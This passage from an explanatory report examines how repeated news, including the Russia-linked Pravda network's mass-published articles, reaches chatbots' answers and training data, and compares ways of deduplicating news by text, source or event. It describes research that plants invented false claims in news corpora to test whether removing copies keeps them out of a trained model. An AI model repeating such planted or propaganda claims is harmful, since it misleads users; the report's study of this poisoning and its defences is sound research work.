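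None of the three questions about famous claims led to a Pravda link. Links appeared only for obscure claims, such as one about American biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material, and doubt that the network has successfully manipulated the models. The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will supply most of the available text on some obscure subjects, whether or not it chose them for their obscurity.

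Later audits also found chatbots citing Russian state sources. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* reports that nearly a fifth of the answers referred to Russian state-controlled outlets. This figure is not comparable with the 5% above, because an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reported that researchers were still finding such citations.

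### Training or search

None of these audits separates what a model learned in training from what it found through search. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would. NewsGuard included two chatbots that don't cite sources, but described no test with search turned off. A link to a Pravda article suggests that the chatbot found the page while answering. A false answer without such a link could have come from training, from another website or from a wrong guess, and 17 of the 21 false answers in the study by Alyukov and colleagues had no Pravda link.

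The network's articles can reach training data through Wikipedia, which many developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used the network's sites as sources. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM* excluded those sites from their corpus because of this risk. Excluding them doesn't filter out the same stories on the state outlets that first published them, and NewsGuard notes that the network keeps adding domains.

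An auditor could separate the influence of training from that of articles read while answering by asking each question with search off, then with search on, and finally with a fixed set of articles in the prompt. Varying the number of copies in that set would show whether reprinting matters or one article is enough. A model whose training data ends before April 2022, when the network launched, would be a useful comparison because it can't have learned from the network's articles in training.

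## Would counting each event once help?

A developer who wants repeated news to have less influence on a model could count each text, source or event once. Counting each text once removes extra reprints. Counting each source once also removes rewrites, so all the articles derived from one agency story or press release together have the weight of a single article. Counting each event once, known as event-level deduplication, groups all the articles about an event, regardless of their wording or who reported them, and gives the group a fixed weight.

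Nobody appears to have trained models on these versions of a news corpus and compared the models' attitudes or values. Researchers have tested how well software can identify copies and events, and some have measured how related methods affect benchmark scores or the false claims a model learns.

### Two events, counted four ways

Suppose event A leads to 1,000 reprints of one agency story, 40 rewrites of that story and 5 independent reports, while event B leads to 3 independent reports. With software that never made a mistake, the events would have these weights:

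| What counts once | Weight of A to B | Agency account's share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,045 : 3 | 99.5% |
| Each text | 46 : 3 | 89% |
| Each source | 6 : 3 | 17% |
| Each event | 1 : 1 | Depends on which article stays |

Counting each event once would give A and B equal weight, but it doesn't determine which account of A the model is trained on. A developer who kept one of A's 1,045 articles at random would keep the agency's account 99.5% of the time. Counting each distinct text once cuts the ratio of A to B from about 348 to 1 to about 15 to 1, but the agency's account still makes up 41 of A's 46 remaining articles. Only counting each source once gives each of the other five reporters as much weight as the agency.

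A softer rule weights each event by the square root of its number of articles. A then outweighs B by about 19 to 1, and the agency's share of A stays at 99.5% if the rule reduces the weight of all of A's articles equally. Using the square root of the number of sources instead gives a ratio of 1.4 to 1.

Text-matching software makes mistakes, and even a low error rate matters when a story has a thousand copies. The program that Metales and colleagues tested missed 8% of lightly edited reprints. At that rate, 80 extra copies of A's agency story would stay in the corpus, and the ratio after text matching would be 126 to 3.

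### How software groups articles by event

Most methods match articles using similar content, shared names and a time limit. In *POLITICS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) grouped 2.3 million articles on American politics from 11 outlets. Their program scored each pair of articles, with 40% of the score for similar vocabulary and 60% for shared names of people, places and organisations. For each article, it then picked the best match from each of the other outlets, provided the two appeared within three days of each other and scored high enough.

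This produced about 1.06 million groups with an average of 4.29 articles each. The groups contain 4.5 million entries in total, but there are only 2.3 million articles, so many articles belong to more than one group. The overlap did no harm to the researchers' project of training a model to recognise ideology, but a rule that counts each event once needs groups that don't overlap.

Škvorc, Ivačič and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time News Story Identification*, tested how closely software can match the way people group news articles by story. They used 6,400 Slovene articles from ten days in March 2023, which a media monitoring company had sorted into 4,028 stories. The best program used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent an article's meaning. It scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human groups and 0 is no better than chance. This score excludes stories with only one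 article, which the researchers tested separately. When the articles arrived in small batches, as they would in a live news feed, the best score was 0.57.

Reports on two football matches can read almost identically, so a program that compares meaning tends to group them as one event. Coverage of a single event can also vary enough that a program splits it. In one test, a program divided the articles about a Slovene photographer among several groups. Adding names helped the software recognise when an article was the only one on its story, but made it slightly worse at grouping the rest.

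Time limits also split long events. Škvorc and colleagues assume that a story lasts at most ten days, and Cagé and colleagues closed a group after one day without new articles. Under either rule, a six-month trial would count as many events, while a bridge closure would count as one.

Even with perfect software, developers would have to decide how large an event is. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) treats Ron DeSantis's announcement of his presidential campaign and a poll in which Nikki Haley overtook him as separate stories. Other researchers might reasonably put both under the Republican primary. The method proposed in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) can sort the same articles into stories, narratives or broad themes, depending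 on how much of each embedding it compares. A war might count as one event at the broadest level and as thousands at the narrowest, so the choice of level could affect the war's weight more than any decision about reprints.

Many articles also report several events. Leung and Perkins (2021), in *Counting Protests in News Articles*, catalogued 42,347 American protests and give an example of a sentence that mentions seven. For the school walkouts over gun control, they recorded 1,468 protests in 779 articles, so there weren't enough articles to keep a different one for each event. They used software to find syndicated copies and suggest labels, but it was not accurate enough to use alone. The two of them read an average of 99 articles a night for four years and matched protests by hand using the date, place and cause.

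Hanley and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing articles into passages of at most 100 words and grouping the passages. They processed 29 million articles from about 4,000 websites and found 146,212 stories. This took the equivalent of 12 days on one graphics processor, which is very little computation compared with training a large model. The main obstacles to event-level deduplication are therefore accuracy and the lack of an agreed definition of an event.

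### Telling a rewrite from a second reporter's work

Counting sources requires software that removes the 40 rewrites of event A and keeps the 5 independent reports. Neural networks trained on examples of copied news detect copies better than programs that match word sequences. When Silcock and colleagues tested both methods against human groupings of old newspaper articles, their network scored 91.5 out of 100 and a MinHash program scored 73.7. But the network's mistakes included linking different articles about one story, articles that shared a quotation, and updates that contained new information. When the researchers ran it on RealNews and checked 50 groups that only the network had found, 20% were wrong.

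General-purpose embeddings have more trouble telling rewrites from independent reports, because two reporters who cover the same event write about the same things. Metales and colleagues compared original articles with language models' rewrites of them and with independent reports of the same event. With 1 as the maximum, the typical similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the embedding model.

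Some developers already delete documents on this basis. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes models small enough to run on a user's device, reports a deduplication threshold of 0.92. With some of the embedding models that Metales and colleagues tested, that threshold would delete a large share of independent reports. Li and colleagues found that 72% of the web pages they matched at similarities between 0.92 and 0.94 were not real duplicates. They used a different embedding model than *MobileLLM-R2* did, so its rate could be lower.

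Metales and colleagues instead looked for new information. Their program lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article, then calculates what share of them is missing from an earlier one. If less than 40% is missing, the program treats the later article as a copy.

In the invented bridge story, the agency's sentence contains Velden, the Orre bridge, Monday, the number two and Ines Falk. The rewrite contains four of these and nothing new, so its score is 0%. Suppose the independent report mentions Velden, the bridge and the mayor, and also names an inspector, a bus driver and the month of March. Three of its six items are new, so its score is 50% and it counts as separate. The researchers found the following for real articles:

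| Later article | Typical share of new items | Treated as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by the language model phi4 | 21% | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 31% | 74% |
| Journalist's article from the same source | 57% | 17% |
| Independent report | 68% | 1% |

The method works well on machine rewrites, as long as nobody tells the machine to invent details. It seldom wrongly flagged an independent report, though the 1% figure is based on one article out of 100. It missed most of the journalists' rewrites because journalists usually add a few names or figures to an agency story or press release. It also can't detect contradictions, because an article in which a minister confirms a claim may contain exactly the same names as one in which the minister denies it.

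If journalists wrote the 40 rewrites of event A, the program would catch about 7 of them, and the ratio of A to B would be about 39 to 3 instead of the ideal 6 to 3. If phi4 wrote them, the program would miss about 4, for a ratio of 10 to 3.

Shared wording was a better sign of a journalist's rewrite than shared names. When software compared an article with one derived from the same source and one reported independently, matching five-word sequences ranked the derived article as more similar about 90% of the time, while matching names did so just over 60% of the time. This is surprising because the researchers had chosen pairs for having little wording in common. The derived articles evidently still kept some passages from the original. Once software has grouped articles by event, it could therefore use a much lower threshold for shared wording than ordinary deduplication does.

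Information from outside the text would also help. Metales and colleagues suggest using agency credits, records of who owns each outlet, and publication times. Hanley and colleagues used the order in which websites published stories to infer which were connected, and found a network of right-leaning sites that look like local newspapers but belong to one company, Metric Media.

*Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about mpox, used a much simpler filter. To remove syndicated text, it deleted every article containing "associated press", "wired" or "reuters". This suited a study that needed varied articles. In a training corpus, the same filter would remove credited agency stories entirely instead of counting them once, and would keep any copy whose publisher had dropped the credit.

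### One report from each copy chain

Metales and colleagues also tested whether removing copies keeps false claims out of a model. They inserted invented claims into 15,084 real news articles and had a language model judge each claim before a second model, the student, trained on it. The judge saw either every report of the claim or only the earliest report from each copy chain. It read the claim and the outlets' names, not the full articles. The judges accepted these shares of the claims:

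| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, in machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two outlets that coordinate | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The improvement for reprints, from 57% to 9%, is partly a result of how the test was designed. The researchers used copy chains that their own text-matching program had found, so the program was almost certain to find them again. In an earlier simulation, where the program missed 8% of copies, phi4 still accepted 33% of the copied lies. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and even one missed copy looks like a second source to the judge. The results for rewrites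 don't have this flaw, because a language model produced the rewrites independently of the detection software.

With copies removed, phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer. Repetition had made Llama more likely to accept both true and false claims, so removing copies made it less likely to accept either. Removing copies had no effect on the two outlets that coordinated, because neither had copied the other.

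With phi4 as the judge, removing copies also reduced the share of copied lies about invented people that the student learned, from 82% to 16%. This happened because the judge rejected more lies, so the student never trained on them. Without a judge, removing copies had made almost no difference to what the student learned. Ordinary pretraining has no such judge, so this experiment gives little reason to expect the same benefit from deduplicating a corpus. The experiment also measures only beliefs.

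Replacing the judge with a simple rule worked badly. When the researchers accepted only claims that appeared in two separate chains, they lost the half of the true claims that had only one source and let through 99% of the lies from outlets that coordinated.

### What one article per event would lose

The first argument against event-level deduplication is that independent reports confirm each other. Suppose five reporters check event A separately, each is right 65% of the time, and the odds were even beforehand. If all five agree on a claim, it is about 96% likely to be true. Keeping one article per event gives this claim the same weight in training as a rumour that one website published. The number of independent reports is an imperfect guide to truth, since reporters also gather wherever a celebrity is, but keeping one article per event discards it completely.

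Counting each event once would also remove differences in framing. Liu and colleagues compare coverage of Donald Trump's positive test for COVID-19. The left-wing site Daily Kos accused Trump of lying about when the test result came, while the Washington Times and Breitbart, both on the right, reported that Trump was doing well and had thanked Americans for their support. A model that trains on only one of these articles learns one side's emphasis and may not learn that outlets disagreed.

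Choosing which article to keep then becomes an editorial decision. FineWeb keeps a random copy. *Reading the News* kept the longest version in each set of copies in a collection of Swedish articles from one publishing group, and *ContinuousBench* likewise describes removing the shorter of two near-duplicates. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest report. The monitoring company that worked with Škvorc and colleagues already ranks the articles in each group by their outlet's reach and uses the top one to represent the story.

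These rules make little difference when choosing between reprints, but they could change a corpus's slant if developers applied them to whole events. Keeping the earliest article would favour news agencies and whoever made the announcement, and ranking by reach would favour established outlets. Hanley and colleagues found that, on the same stories, websites with a good factual record generally leaned left and supported Ukraine, while unreliable sites leaned furthest right and were most hostile to Ukraine. Choosing one kind of site over the other for thousands of events could therefore shift the attitudes in the text considerably, though nobody has measured the effect on a model.

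Counting each event once also discards editors' collective judgment about what matters. Of the 4,028 Slovene stories, 3,199 had only one article and the largest had 134. The single-article stories made up half of all articles. If each story counted once, they would get 79% of the weight, and the largest story would count no more than an e-sports report that only one website published. This might suit a developer who wants a model to know about obscure events, but it would be a poor way to teach a model which events people considered important.

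There is some evidence that the number of copies carries useful information. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on different selections from a filtered web corpus. Each selection contained 138 billion tokens out of 3.8 trillion. They averaged the scores on 22 tasks and also tested the models on multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing gives about 25%:

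| How the researchers chose documents | 22 tasks | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of copies, kept or dropped together | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| One copy of each document, then at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| At random, copies included | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of documents that had about seven or more | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of documents that ranked high on both quality and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

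Random selection did better than removing all the copies first because it favours documents with many copies. A document that appears 20 times has about a 52% chance of having at least one copy selected, compared with 3.6% for a document that appears once. Keeping whole groups of copies did worst. The number of copies was therefore useful for choosing documents, but repeating the chosen ones many times was harmful.

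This result may not apply to news, because the corpus covered the whole web and many of its copies probably came from repeated crawling. The scores also don't measure attitudes. Random selection leaves many copies of a very widely reprinted story, since 3.6% of event A's 1,000 reprints is 36 copies.

### Choices that counting can't change

News organisations and the institutions they cover decide which events become news, and counting each event once would not change that. A police force that announced a thousand arrests would still have a thousand events in the corpus. In the French data that Cagé and colleagues collected, most events concerned information already in the public domain. Counting each event once would leave that proportion unchanged and might give minor announcements more influence, because each would count as much as a major investigation.

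Liu and colleagues point out that outlets reveal their ideology partly through the events and people they choose to cover. An outlet that reports every crime by immigrants and no crimes against them can be accurate in every article and never copy anyone. Detecting this slant requires comparing coverage across events, whereas deduplication looks for repeated coverage of the same event.

Governments that publish many distinct articles would also keep most of their advantage. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports that 58 million state-media articles remain after counting each web address once. Outside English, the number fell only from 39 million to 37 million, probably because FineWeb2 had already removed copies across all its snapshots.

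Counting sources doesn't determine whose statements remain in the data, either. Five reporters who attend the same press conference in Velden count as five sources, and all of them may quote only the mayor. A developer could also limit the total weight of any one institution's statements across all events. That would reduce the influence of a busy press office, but it would also remove ordinary information about what the police or the government did, and it would require software that can trace every statement to its speaker.

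### Caps, softer weights and labels

A developer could cap the number of sources per event instead of keeping every copy or only one. With a limit of three, A and B would have equal weight, and A could still contribute three separate accounts. The limit should apply to sources rather than articles, because there is about a 95% chance that ten articles chosen at random from event A would all give the agency's account.

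Fang and colleagues tested a rule that kept more copies of higher-quality documents, up to four of each. It scored 46.0 on the 22 tasks, almost the same as keeping one copy of the best documents. When they had less text to choose from, a gradual rule like this did best, so developers who work in languages with little news might have good reason to repeat some articles.

Softer weights let an event's influence grow more slowly than its coverage. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *xGen-small Technical Report* that several widely used deduplication methods already have roughly this effect, with a document's weight rising with the logarithm of its number of copies. If each event's weight were the logarithm of one plus its number of articles, A would outweigh B by 5 to 1. This keeps some of the information about importance, while a thousandth reprint adds almost no weight.

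Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce object to fixing such weights during data cleaning, because researchers then can't separate the effect of copy counts from everything else. Their program records how many times each document appeared, in how many crawl snapshots and on how many web domains, and it keeps several versions of each document. Developers choose the weights later, when they select text for training. *K2-V2* similarly argues for removing copies first and then repeating documents deliberately.

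These records would be particularly useful for news because they separate widely reprinted stories from pages that a crawler saved repeatedly. Nijkamp and colleagues treat frequency as one sign of quality, though they acknowledge that the published evidence for this is limited. A developer who used these records to reward documents for appearing on many domains would give extra weight to the agency copy and press releases that outlets reprint most.

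Labeling copies keeps even more information. In *Southern Newswires*, McRae (2025) traced 9.57 million agency articles in newspapers from the American South to 1.77 million original dispatches, an average of 5.4 versions each. McRae kept the copies and gave every version of a dispatch the same identification number, so historians can study how local editors altered agency reports during the civil rights movement. Someone training a model could use these numbers to try different weights for repeated articles without searching for copies again.

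A developer could also put the label in the training text, for example by adding a line to each reprint that names the original agency. The model might then learn to connect the claim with the agency instead of with hundreds of newspapers. Nobody appears to have tested this in training. Similar labels in prompts had mixed effects on the models that Metales and colleagues tested, so labels may not work as intended in training either.

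The most promising combination is probably to group articles by event, count the sources in each group, and let an event's weight rise slowly with its number of sources. With square-root weights, A would outweigh B by 1.4 to 1 under ideal conditions, and the agency would supply a sixth of A's text. If the software caught only 17% of journalists' rewrites, A would outweigh B by 3.6 to 1, and the agency's account would make up 87% of A's text. Better detection of rewrites would therefore improve the balance of accounts within an event more than a better formula for weighting events would.
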